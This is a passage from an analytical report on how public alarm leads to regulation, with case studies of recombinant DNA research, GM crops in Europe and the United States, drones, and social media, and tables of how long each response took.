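| Lawless, and Mazur's 31 cases | News had worried part of the public | Uncertain, but probably the smallest |
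| *Late Lessons*, first volume | Early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action | Far too low |
| Hansen and Tickner | Someone had called the regulation unnecessary | Probably too high, and most outcomes are missing |
| Green | Prominent alarms with calls for action and a known outcome | Probably too high |
| AI Impacts | Well-known events that activists used to seek new policies | Probably too high |

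Some conditions for including an alarm on a list don't cause this problem. A forecaster can see whether politicians have endorsed an alarm before any rule exists, so it is reasonable to measure how often regulation followed endorsed alarms. Green's requirement that the outcome be known is harder to defend, because it can exclude recent alarms that are still waiting for a law. The rate of regulation among alarms that already have political support is also of little use for predicting what will happen at an earlier stage, when only a few scientists are worried.

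## Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

Two alarms about genetic engineering, one over recombinant DNA and one over modified crops, are documented well enough to date most of the official responses and to see which rules were already on the way. A list of alarms would show little of this. The crop alarm also allows a comparison, since Europe and the United States faced the same products in the same years and treated them very differently. Both alarms are famous, so they can't show how often regulation follows alarm.

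### The scientists' warning

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. When they put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, the cell copies it and can use it to make substances such as human insulin.

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the result into living E. coli, but Berg gave up the experiment after another scientist raised concerns, as Grace relates in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). A year later, at a conference, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to look into the dangers. The journal Science published their letter in September 1973.

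The academy appointed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 asked scientists to put off certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. Some scientists disagreed, but according to Grace they all complied. No government had ordered this moratorium, so it doesn't count as regulation. But it allowed time to assess the risks while few people had much to lose, which is what Wansley later wanted official moratoria to do.

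The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most of the participants were scientists, but lawyers, officials and reporters also came. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the program. The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead with suitable precautions but that nobody should yet do the most dangerous ones. Grace writes that the conference ended the moratorium, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes a recommendation to extend it, and both are partly right. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against the organizers' statement, as did two other eminent biologists.

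In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines came 33 months after the published letter, 23 months after the call for a moratorium and 16 months after the conference.

### Why a funding agency could act quickly

The NIH could make compliance a condition of its grants, so it didn't need a new law and avoided most of the procedure that slows down binding rules. It also started with a proposal written largely by people who would have to follow it.

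The risk of legislation also gave the scientists a reason to cooperate. Nisbet and Huge (2006) write in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* that the scientists at Asilomar asked for NIH oversight because they feared that Congress might legislate. Grace also lists this risk, along with legal liability and the cooperation of funders, among the factors that seemed to matter.

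The guidelines are hard to place on the outcome ladder because they worked much like a binding agency rule for university laboratories, which could lose their NIH money for breaking them, but were only advice for companies that paid for their own research. Scientists outside the NIH's reach followed them voluntarily, according to Grace. The lack of enforcement over private research was about to matter more, since Boyer and an investor had founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, two months before the guidelines came out.

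Other technologies may not be regulated as quickly as recombinant DNA research was. The people who raised the alarm were leading molecular biologists, and the rules applied mainly to them and their colleagues. When outsiders raise an alarm about an industry, the industry usually has no draft rules to offer and has good reasons to resist regulation.

### Cambridge legislates and Congress doesn't

In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The next month the city council called for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, knowing that the council might ban the research if the board couldn't agree on rules.

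The council passed an ordinance in February 1977, eight months after the hearing and 41 months after the 1973 letter. It went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, and it applied regardless of who funded the research. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley, San Diego and several other places held similar debates. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Cambridge soon became a center of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance evidently didn't drive companies away, though two famous universities would have attracted them in any case.

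The Cambridge city council could act faster than Congress because it had fewer people to persuade and the laboratories were nearby, but only a federal statute could bind private companies across the country. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research, while the leading House bill would have extended the NIH's standards to everyone. Committees in both houses approved bills, but neither house had passed one by the end of 1978.

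Part of the reason was that the science changed. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened strain of E. coli used in laboratories was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Other experiments suggested that DNA also moves between species in nature. Grace points out that scientists hadn't known this at the time of Asilomar. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, citing new evidence.

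Many biologists also lobbied against a statute, including some who had supported the guidelines. Members of Congress disagreed about whether a federal law should override local ones such as the Cambridge ordinance. Nobody had fallen ill, and the guidelines seemed to be working, so officials could reasonably believe they had dealt with the problem. Kingdon gave that belief as one reason policy windows close. All of these factors made a statute less likely, and one case can't show which mattered most.

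The failure was also what a base rate would have suggested. Only 1.5% of the immigration bills in Schuck's thesis became law. If sixteen bills each had that chance, independently of one another, the chance of at least one law would be:

1 − 0.985¹⁶ = 0.21, or 21%

Bills on the same subject tend to fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower. Immigration decades later was a different kind of issue, so the comparison is rough, but many bills are weaker evidence of a coming law than they may seem.

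The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. It kept loosening them as evidence accumulated, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. The agency could do this by revising its own document. A statute passed at the height of the alarm in 1977 might have lasted much longer, because Congress would have had to find the time and votes to change it.

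### Crop rules that came before the alarm

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant with DNA that scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The main GM crops of the 1990s were soybeans that could survive a weedkiller and corn that made its own insecticide.

The NIH's original guidelines prohibited releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. After loosening them, the agency approved an outdoor test of Ice-Minus, a bacterium altered to protect plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin campaigned against this kind of research. *Politically Corrected Science*, a history of early US policy on agricultural biotechnology, describes how the product went through several agencies, a congressional hearing and many legal actions before anyone could use it outdoors. It also reports that at the height of the dispute, from 1984 to 1986, the Reagan administration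 rejected new laws or regulations that might slow the technology or make the United States less competitive.

In 1986 the Reagan administration issued a framework that divided responsibility for biotechnology among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics rather than by the method used to make it, and to rely on existing laws. Nisbet and Huge write that the administration was partly trying to prevent Congress from passing a special law on biotechnology. People at Asilomar who feared a statute had also offered a milder alternative.

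There was little press alarm at the time. Nisbet and Huge found 767 articles on plant biotechnology in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1978 to 2004. Only 26 appeared in 1986 and 31 in 1987, and through most of the 1990s the two papers together published fewer than 20 a year. The United States loosened some of its rules during this quiet period, before the main alarm began. In 1992 the FDA decided that companies would not need its approval before selling most GM foods, and the Department of Agriculture soon let companies begin many field trials after simply notifying it.

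European governments also acted before the alarm, but they chose a stricter system. A 1990 directive required anyone who wanted to release or sell a GM organism to get permission first, and let each member state object to an approval that would apply in all of them. The 1999 halt depended on this requirement, so the most important European rule came almost nine years before the British media alarm.

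### The British media storm

Until 1996 British coverage of biotechnology was generally positive, and shoppers readily bought tomato paste labelled as GM. In *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’*, a report for the UK Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) identify two events that changed this that year. In March the government announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. In the autumn, American shipments of mixed GM and ordinary soybeans began to arrive, which made it hard for food companies to label their products accurately.

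In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He hadn't published his results, and his institute suspended him. On February 12, 1999, the Guardian printed a letter from about twenty scientists supporting his work. GM food then led the national news for eight to ten days. The Daily Mail and the Independent on Sunday had started campaigns for a moratorium a few days before the letter appeared.

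Durant and Lindsey call this a media storm, and it very likely meets the usual test for one, although they counted articles rather than shares of the front page. In the two days when the storm began, political journalists wrote 45% of the news stories whose authors Durant and Lindsey could classify, and science journalists wrote none. By then the leader of the opposition was demanding a moratorium and the prime minister was refusing one, so part of the coverage that put pressure on politicians came from politicians' own arguments.

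Afterward the government reformed and partly tightened its system for approving releases of GM crops. In November 1999, nine months after the storm, it agreed with the industry that farmers would not grow the crops commercially while researchers tested their effects on wildlife, but this agreement was voluntary. Some measures had come too early to count as responses. The agriculture minister announced on January 31, almost two weeks before the letter, that restaurants would have to label GM food, and EU labeling rules had taken effect the previous September.

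### The European halt and the laws that followed

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, when it cleared a GM sweet corn for import. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had better rules on labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

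The declaration came only four months after the British media storm, but approvals had stopped before the storm, so it can't explain the whole halt. Britain, where researchers measured coverage most closely, was also not among the five countries that led the effort to stop approvals. Testing whether alarm predicted the halt would require similar counts from those five.

Opinion surveys don't show how much of the rise in European opposition to GM organisms came before the halt. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked about biotechnology in the autumn of 1996 and again at the end of 1999, after the halt. AI Impacts reports that opposition rose by double digits in many European countries between those years.

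The EU then passed two sets of laws. In March 2001, 25 months after the storm, it replaced the 1990 directive with a stricter one. However, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had put forward this revision in February 1998, after the soybeans arrived but before the storm began. In September 2003 the EU adopted regulations on GM food and on labeling and tracing, which the Commission had proposed in 2001. These regulations are better evidence that binding rules can follow a storm, though they came more than four and a half years after it.

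AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that the EU moratorium "persists today", which is wrong about approvals. Nisbet and Huge date its end to spring 2004, when about thirty products were still waiting, and the EU has since approved dozens for import. The claim is more accurate about farming. Since 2015, an EU law has let member states ban the cultivation of a GM crop for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them have used it. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, acknowledges in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that farmers have grown almost none in Europe, and attributes this to opposition from consumers and the market. A database entry that said only "moratorium" would not distinguish a ban on imports from restrictions on planting.

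### An American alarm with little effect

Alarm also surged in the United States. In May 1999 researchers reported in *Nature* that monarch butterfly caterpillars had died in a laboratory after eating pollen from GM corn. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups found traces of StarLink, a GM corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells within days, other companies followed, and StarLink's developer lost an estimated $100 million.

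StarLink was in many ways a good focusing event because it involved a familiar food, a clear breach of the rules and, according to reports that December, an agency that had known about the contamination since 1997. But Nisbet and Huge found that regulation changed only incrementally, if at all. Representative Dennis Kucinich proposed bills on labeling and safety testing every year through 2005, and none passed.

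One likely reason is that the surge was small. A search of the Times and the Post for 2000 found 155 articles on plant biotechnology, compared with 463 on defective Firestone tires and 702 on the antitrust case against Microsoft. Only eight stories on plant biotechnology appeared on the two papers' front pages that year. The Times usually ran about 235 front-page stories a month, so even if all eight had appeared there, they would have made up less than 0.3% of its front-page stories for the year. That is far below the usual threshold for a media storm. The news also competed with coverage of a disputed presidential election.

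The FDA responded by holding public meetings in three cities in late 1999. In January 2001 it published draft guidance for companies that wanted to label their food voluntarily. It also proposed a binding rule that would have required companies to notify it before selling new GM foods, but never finalized it.

Congress passed a labeling law in July 2016, 17 years after the monarch study. It requires companies to disclose GM ingredients but lets them use a digital code instead of words. The alarm of 1999 probably doesn't explain this law. A newer campaign had persuaded Vermont to require labels, and food companies wanted Congress to stop each state from setting its own rules. The federal law overrode Vermont's, which had taken effect only weeks earlier.

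### Why Europe and the United States diverged

The BSE crisis is the most familiar explanation. It damaged trust in official assurances about food just before GM soybeans arrived. Durant and Lindsey found that 25% of British articles on GM food mentioned BSE or a related term in January 1999, before the storm began, and 13% did over the whole five months. They take this as strong confirmation that BSE helped set off the storm, but the count shows only that reporters connected the two subjects. BSE also can't explain opposition in countries it had hardly affected. Austria banned a GM corn in early 1997, nearly five years before it found BSE in one of its own cattle.

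A lack of trust in regulators may have mattered more widely. A poll in early February 1999 found that most British people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* describes a public that trusted Greenpeace more than a government it considered secretive. This description fits Britain well, but the British government still resisted a moratorium. *Seeds, food and trade wars* compares opinion polls in Europe and the United States and finds some differences in attitudes to biotechnology. However, it considers it tenuous to attribute the later trade dispute over the EU's halt directly to public opinion, and suggests that interest groups on each side were a more likely cause.

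Supermarkets reacted faster than governments did. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in April 1998, ten months before the media storm. Sainsbury's, which had sold plenty of labeled GM tomato paste, later said it would stop selling GM food. In an angry commentary, Nettleton (1999) argued that campaigners had never really wanted labels and would accept only the removal of the food. Retailers could drop an ingredient at little cost because they didn't own the technology. After they did, a halt to approvals threatened fewer European businesses. The withdrawal also shows that alarm can change a market without changing the law, so a product's disappearance from shops is not evidence that it was regulated.

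Industry was stronger in the United States, where farmers were planting GM varieties on more than half of their soybean land by 1999. A ban would have hurt those farmers as well as the seed companies, much as Collingridge would have predicted. Few European farmers had anything to lose from a ban. But the strength of the industry doesn't explain everything. The British government firmly supported GM food and had promised £13 million for biotechnology in January 1999, yet commercial planting became politically impossible for a time.

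National vetoes explain best how opposition turned into a halt. In 1999 the EU's fifteen governments had 87 votes between them, weighted roughly by population, and an approval needed 62. The five countries that signed the June declaration had 30:

France 10 + Italy 10 + Greece 5 + Denmark 3 + Luxembourg 2 = 30

The other ten had 57 votes, five too few to approve a crop. The Commission could still have approved one if the ministers failed to decide in time. It had done this for an insect-resistant corn in January 1997, over the objections of most governments. The blocking votes worked partly because the Commission chose not to do this again after the declaration.

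Decisions were hard to reach in both Europe and the United States, but deadlock had opposite effects. In Europe, a GM crop needed permission, so deadlock kept it out. In the United States, most GM foods could be sold without FDA approval and the other two agencies had already cleared the main crops, so deadlock left them on the market. The theory of punctuated equilibrium implies that institutional friction makes new restrictions rare, but this holds only where a product is legal until a government acts. Where a product needs approval first, friction makes restrictions more likely to last, and even a brief alarm may stop approvals for years.

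Nisbet and Huge emphasize who took part in the decisions. American officials kept the subject within specialist agencies, where industry and scientists had the most influence and arguments about ethics or small farmers counted for little. European decisions involved consumer, labor and environmental groups. American editors likewise gave the StarLink story mostly to business and science reporters, while in Britain political reporters covered GM food. It is difficult to say whether those reporters helped make it a political issue or wrote about it because party leaders were already fighting over it.

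### Loosening European rules after 25 years

The EU's 2001 directive came to cover gene editing, which barely existed when governments passed the law. Gene editing lets scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the directive applied to plants made with such newer methods, so rules from the period of alarm over GM food became a barrier to them. Downs expected institutions created during an alarm to outlast public interest, and laws can outlast it too.

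In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the old rules did not suit some of these plants, and in July 2023 the Commission proposed to loosen them. Parliament and the governments reached a political agreement on December 3, 2025, according to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*, six governments voted against the text in April 2026 and three abstained. Austria, one of the six, objected that the law would remove all risk assessment for many of the plants. Parliament gave its final approval on June 17.

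The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have only changes that could also have happened in nature or through conventional breeding, and the law treats them much like any other plant. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GM rules. In their negotiating position of March 2025, the member states also wanted each country to be able to ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *European Union takes giant leap forward toward embracing technologically enhanced agriculture* (2025).

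The old laws still cover crops that contain genes from species they couldn't breed with. They also cover gene-edited plants designed to survive weedkillers or produce known insecticides, the two traits that dominated GM farming in the 1990s. The European Commission says the new regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has sued Parliament and the Council over the regulation, and that a group of organic breeders has brought a separate case.

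It is hard to tell from surveys whether Europe loosened its rules because the alarm had faded. In Eurobarometer polls, the share of people who worried about GM organisms in food was 62% in 2005 and 66% in 2010, years after approvals had resumed. In 2019 only 27% chose GM ingredients as one of their main concerns about food, but that figure isn't directly comparable because people could choose only a few items from a list, while the earlier polls asked about each item separately. That worry persisted until at least 2010 counts against the tech panic cycle, in which fear subsides as people get used to a technology, though Europeans had little chance to get used to crops that farmers weren't growing.

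The official reasons for the change were mainly scientific and economic. The regulation cites evidence about safety, the difficulty of distinguishing some edited plants from ordinary ones in laboratory tests, and hopes for crops that resist drought and disease. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) stresses competitiveness and reduced dependence on imports.

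The NIH began loosening its guidelines after two and a half years, while the EU took a little over 25 years to loosen its 2001 directive. The quality of the evidence may explain part of the difference, but the number of people who had to agree also explains part of it. The NIH could rewrite its own guidelines, whereas the EU needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and enough votes among 27 governments. Needing that much agreement makes a law slower to pass and also harder to loosen later, so a forecaster who expects regulation to disappear when the headlines do will usually be too early.

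### How long each response took

The lags depend on the starting date. The table measures recombinant DNA lags from the September 1973 letter. Measuring from the July 1974 call for a moratorium would make each of them ten months shorter. The table measures EU lags from the British controversy of February 1999 and gives the lag from the first GM soybean shipments, in November 1996, in parentheses. It measures lags for American crops from the May 1999 monarch study. The 1986 US framework and the 1990 European directive have no lag because they came before all of these starting dates for crops.

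| Alarm | Response | Level | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | Senate hearing | Hearing or inquiry | April 1975 | 19 months |
| | NIH guidelines | Guidelines, but binding on laboratories with NIH money | June 1976 | 33 months |
| | Cambridge's temporary halt | Moratorium, local | July 1976 | 34 months |
| | Cambridge ordinance | Statute, local | February 1977 | 41 months |
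| | Federal bills | Statute | Failed in 1977–78 | None |
| | First major loosening of the guidelines | Loosening | December 1978 | 63 months |
| GM crops, EU | Declaration by five governments | Moratorium on approvals, already begun in practice | June 1999 | 4 months (31) |
| | New directive on releases | Statute, proposed before the storm | March 2001 | 25 months (52) |
| | Regulations on food, labeling and tracing | Statute | September 2003 | 55 months (82) |
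| | Law on new genomic techniques | Loosening, from July 2028 | June 2026 | About 27 years (about 30) |
| GM crops, US | FDA public meetings | Hearing or inquiry | November 1999 | 6 months |
| | FDA draft guidance on voluntary labels | Guidelines | January 2001 | 20 months |
| | FDA rule on notification | Binding agency rule | Proposed in January 2001, never finished | None |
| | Federal labeling law | Statute, after a newer campaign | July 2016 | About 17 years |

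## Drones and social media

Until 2016 an American company needed individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone for business. Regulatory deadlock kept commercial drones off the market, as it did with GM crops in Europe, so companies that wanted to fly them asked for rules. Social media also alarmed people, but social media companies needed nobody's permission to operate and usually benefited when regulation was delayed.

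### Rules the drone industry asked for

In February 2012, after five years of trying and 23 short extensions, Congress renewed the FAA's authority. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2012), a trade magazine, reported that the industry association AUVSI had "played an instrumental role" in drafting the sections on drones. The law, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 658*, ordered a plan to "safely accelerate" the entry of civilian drones into American airspace by September 30, 2015. It also barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a national club's safety guidelines. The drone sections don't mention privacy.

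The law required a rule for small drones by mid-2014. Within three months of the law's passage, the drone industry group AUVSI wrote to the transportation secretary that the industry considered the rule "urgently needed", according to sUAS News' *AUVSI Presses DOT to Release Small UAS Proposed Rule* (2012). Precision Farming Dealer reported that farm groups also asked for rules. The FAA published its final rule, Part 107, in June 2016, 52 months after Congress ordered it and about two years late. The rule let companies fly drones under 55 pounds in daylight, within the pilot's sight and usually below 400 feet, if the pilot had passed a test.

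Part 107 is a binding agency rule on the outcome ladder because it puts duties on pilots, but overall it made commercial drone flying much easier. Congress ordered the rule in 2012, and it came out in 2016. In the data that Sheshadri and colleagues collected, drone coverage was most frequent and most negative in 2015, so someone comparing headlines with rules could easily mistake Part 107 for a response to alarm.

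Industry demand made a rule likely, but not soon. Amazon and other retailers spent millions of dollars lobbying for permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to DroneLife, since deliveries depend on it. Congress ordered a general rule on such flights in May 2024, and the FAA proposed one in August 2025, nine years after Part 107.

The industry had one advantage that most campaigners lack. Congress has to pass a bill renewing the FAA's authority every few years, and a drone provision can become law as part of that bill. Congress added drone provisions to aviation laws in 2012, 2016, 2018 and 2024. The usual low chance that a separate bill will pass is therefore a poor guide to whether drone legislation will pass.

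### Privacy and police drones

Alarm about privacy grew after the 2012 law, partly because of it. In April 2012 Representatives Edward Markey and Joe Barton wrote to the head of the FAA about drones. The campaign group EPIC later filed their letter in its lawsuit over drone privacy. A House subcommittee held a hearing in July. In a 2014 Pew Research Center poll, 63% of Americans said it would be a change for the worse if personal and commercial drones could fly through most US airspace.

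State legislatures acted first. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Virginia enacted a two-year moratorium on police use of drones, except in emergencies, on April 3, 2013, and about a week later Idaho required police to get a warrant to use them. Both laws came 12 months after the letter. Legislators in Idaho and Florida passed their limits unanimously, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

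The California State Assembly's *Recent State Drone Legislation*, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that legislators introduced drone bills in 43 states in 2013 and that 13 states passed laws. Four of the 13 only funded drone programs, so nine of the 43 states passed some kind of restriction, a rough success rate of 21%. The rate would be lower across all states, because these 43 all had legislators interested enough to write a bill.

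The pace then slowed. According to the ACLU of Texas (2014), by late April 2014 legislators had introduced bills in 36 states that year and passed them in three, though bills were still active in 22. The states where bills were easiest to pass may have acted first.

The ACLU of Texas found that most of the new laws required police to get a warrant before using a drone to gather evidence. Few police departments owned drones in 2013, so a restriction disrupted little of their existing work, and both liberals and conservatives disliked the idea of police watching from the air. Legislators could borrow the search warrant, a rule they already understood, which helped them avoid the lack of knowledge that Collingridge expected to make early rules fail.

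Congress never passed a general law on drone privacy. In 2014 the FAA refused EPIC's request to make privacy rules, and in May 2016 a group convened by the Commerce Department agreed on voluntary practices. The agreement came 49 months after the letter, four times as long as the first state laws took.

### Crashes and near misses

In January 2015 a small drone crashed on the White House lawn. That summer, firefighters in California grounded aircraft because hobbyists were flying drones near wildfires. Pilots had reported more than 650 drone sightings that year by August 9, compared with 238 in all of 2014. The transportation secretary announced in October that owners would have to register their drones, and the FAA issued the rule in December, 11 months after the White House crash.

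The FAA went from announcement to rule in only eight weeks because it skipped the usual public comment period, citing safety risks. Part 107 went through the full procedure. Alarm may therefore speed up a rule by giving an agency a reason to use an emergency procedure, even when the agency already had the power to act.

Officials had also expected far fewer drones. Hampton (2014), of the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, told a House subcommittee in December that the FAA predicted roughly 7,500 active drones in the United States within five years. Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first month of the new system. Most were hobbyists. The prediction may not have been meant to include them, but Congress had also left them outside the FAA's authority.

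John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA couldn't make owners of model aircraft register, because the exemption in the 2012 law forbade it. Congress restored registration that December in a defense bill and repealed the exemption in 2018. Anyone who recorded only the FAA's 2015 rule would miss the seven months when it did not apply to hobbyists.

Remote identification, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position, took much longer. It dates to the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The FAA finished the rule in December 2020 and began full enforcement in March 2024. The rule followed alarm from police and security agencies, which wanted to know who was flying a drone near an airport or stadium, but much of the industry wanted it too. The FAA had made clear that it would not allow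 routine flights over people until drones could identify themselves, and it issued the rule allowing those flights on the same day as the remote identification rule.

Later American restrictions came from other worries. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which in practice keeps them off the US market. The US Army had stopped using drones made by the Chinese company DJI more than eight years earlier. Also in December 2025, a defense law gave state and local police new powers to disable dangerous drones, a year after mysterious lights over New Jersey received heavy news coverage. The White House later said that many of the lights were drones the FAA had authorized.

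### Gatwick

On December 19, 2018, staff at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. The airport closed the runway for most of the next 33 hours, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never charged anyone, and nobody produced a confirmed photograph of a drone. The incident was still a powerful focusing event because the disruption was real, whatever its cause.

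Drone owners in Britain had to register and pass an online test from November 2019. The government had made this requirement law in May 2018, seven months before Gatwick airport closed, so the closure did not prompt it. The clearest response to the closure was a wider no-fly zone around airports, which ministers introduced in March 2019. They needed less than three months because they could amend an existing order, which had set the limit at one kilometer from an airport's boundary.

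New police powers to make drones land and to search for them required a statute, which Parliament passed in April 2021, 28 months after the disruption. The government had promised a drone bill in 2017, so even these powers were partly planned before the disruption. Since January 2026, Britain has also required a theory test for anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors, and some new models must have remote identification.

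The European Union changed its rules in the same period, without any clear link to Gatwick. In July 2018 it gave itself authority over small drones, which national governments had regulated until then. The European Commission adopted common operating rules in May 2019, five months after Gatwick, but the EU's aviation agency had published a draft in February 2018. The rules have applied since the end of 2020. They sort flights by risk, so riskier flights need permission but flying a small drone within the pilot's sight does not. Like Part 107, they put duties on pilots and gave companies one set of rules instead of many.

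This table starts each lag from the event or letter that best marks the alarm.

| Starting point | Response | Level | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, US, April 2012 | House subcommittee hearing | Hearing or inquiry | July 2012 | 3 months |
| | Virginia's halt to police drones | Moratorium, state | April 2013 | 12 months |
| | Idaho's warrant requirement | Statute, state | April 2013 | 12 months |
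| | Voluntary privacy practices | Guidelines | May 2016 | 49 months |
| | General federal privacy law for drones | Statute | Never passed | None |
| Safety, US, January 2015 | Senate subcommittee hearing | Hearing or inquiry | March 2015 | 2 months |
| | Registration | Binding agency rule | December 2015 | 11 months |
| | Order to develop remote identification | Statute | July 2016 | 18 months |
| | Remote identification | Binding agency rule | December 2020 | 71 months |
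| Gatwick, UK, December 2018 | Wider no-fly zones | Binding rule | March 2019 | 3 months |
| | Police powers | Statute, partly under way | April 2021 | 28 months |
| Industry request, US | Order to admit drones | Statute | February 2012 | No alarm |
| | Part 107 | Binding agency rule | June 2016 | 52 months from the order |

### Four surges of alarm about social media

The first surge of alarm followed the American election of November 2016, when reporters found that false stories had spread widely on Facebook. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought about 3,000 advertisements. Lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter testified to Congress the next month. Senators also introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements, but it never passed.

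The second alarm began in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress within a month. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy agreement, so the largest American response relied on powers the agency already had.

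In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents, including research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Frances Haugen, the former employee who had copied the documents, testified in early October. Unlike the earlier surges of alarm, this one was largely about children.

The start of concern over teenagers' mental health is harder to date. It had been growing since at least 2017, and rose again after the US surgeon general issued an advisory in May 2023 and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation* in March 2024. Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had caused much of the rise in anxiety and depression among young people. Other researchers thought the evidence for a causal effect was weak. As with the health warnings Mazur studied, politicians had to respond before anyone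 had settled whether the alarm was justified.

### Statutes in Europe and Australia

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people more control over their personal data and allowed large fines. The European Commission proposed it in 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2016, before even the first surge. The date a law takes effect can be misleading. The regulation took effect in May 2018, ten weeks after the Cambridge Analytica reports, which makes it look like a fast response to them.

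The Digital Services Act is a better candidate. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022, 55 months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. It requires platforms to handle complaints about illegal content, explain how they recommend posts and, if they are very large, assess the risks their services create. Because it mostly leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, governments that disagree about speech could support the same procedures. It has applied in full since February 2024, and the Commission imposed the first fine under it, €120 million on X, in December 2025.

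Britain took longer. The government promised a law in May 2018 and published detailed plans in April 2019. In between, the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself after seeing posts about suicide and self-harm, told the press about them. Ministers published a draft bill in May 2021, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, 67 months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. Platforms have had to protect children from harmful content since July 2025.

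Earlier versions of the British bill would also have made large platforms deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults. Many Conservatives objected that companies would delete lawful opinions, and in November 2022 the government dropped this part but kept the equivalent duties for children.

Australia moved fastest once it had settled on a proposal. In May 2024 News Corp's newspapers began a campaign to raise the minimum age for social media to 16. The leader of the opposition backed a ban in June, and in September the prime minister promised to set a minimum age. Parliament passed the law in November, eight days after the government introduced it. A parliamentary inquiry into social media had reported that month without recommending a ban. The newspapers were a good example of availability entrepreneurs with something to gain, since News Corp was in a dispute with Facebook's owner,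 Meta, which had announced in March that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news.

Politicians in the same parliament also treated limits on children's access differently from rules on content. In the week parliament passed the age limit, the government abandoned a bill against online misinformation because it lacked the votes in the Senate. Both measures covered mostly the same companies, which had opposed the age limit.

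The law took effect in December 2025. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the online safety regulator's finding that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% that month to 42.1% in March. The share using a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, some with fake or borrowed accounts. Both sets of figures cover only the first three months. A forecast that Australia would ban young children from holding accounts came true, but it would have been wrong to predict that most would stop using social media.

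In June 2026 the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to Stanciuc's *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (2026). The law also faces two constitutional challenges, one from a rights group and one from Reddit. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes the hearings, which began on November 3. The government defended the law as a "modest" step, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026).

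Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have since moved toward similar laws, Xinhua reported in June. They share some of Australia's alarm, but they can also copy an existing law. If they pass one, the delay between alarm and law will be weaker evidence of how quickly alarm leads to regulation in a country that acts first.

### American states and Congress

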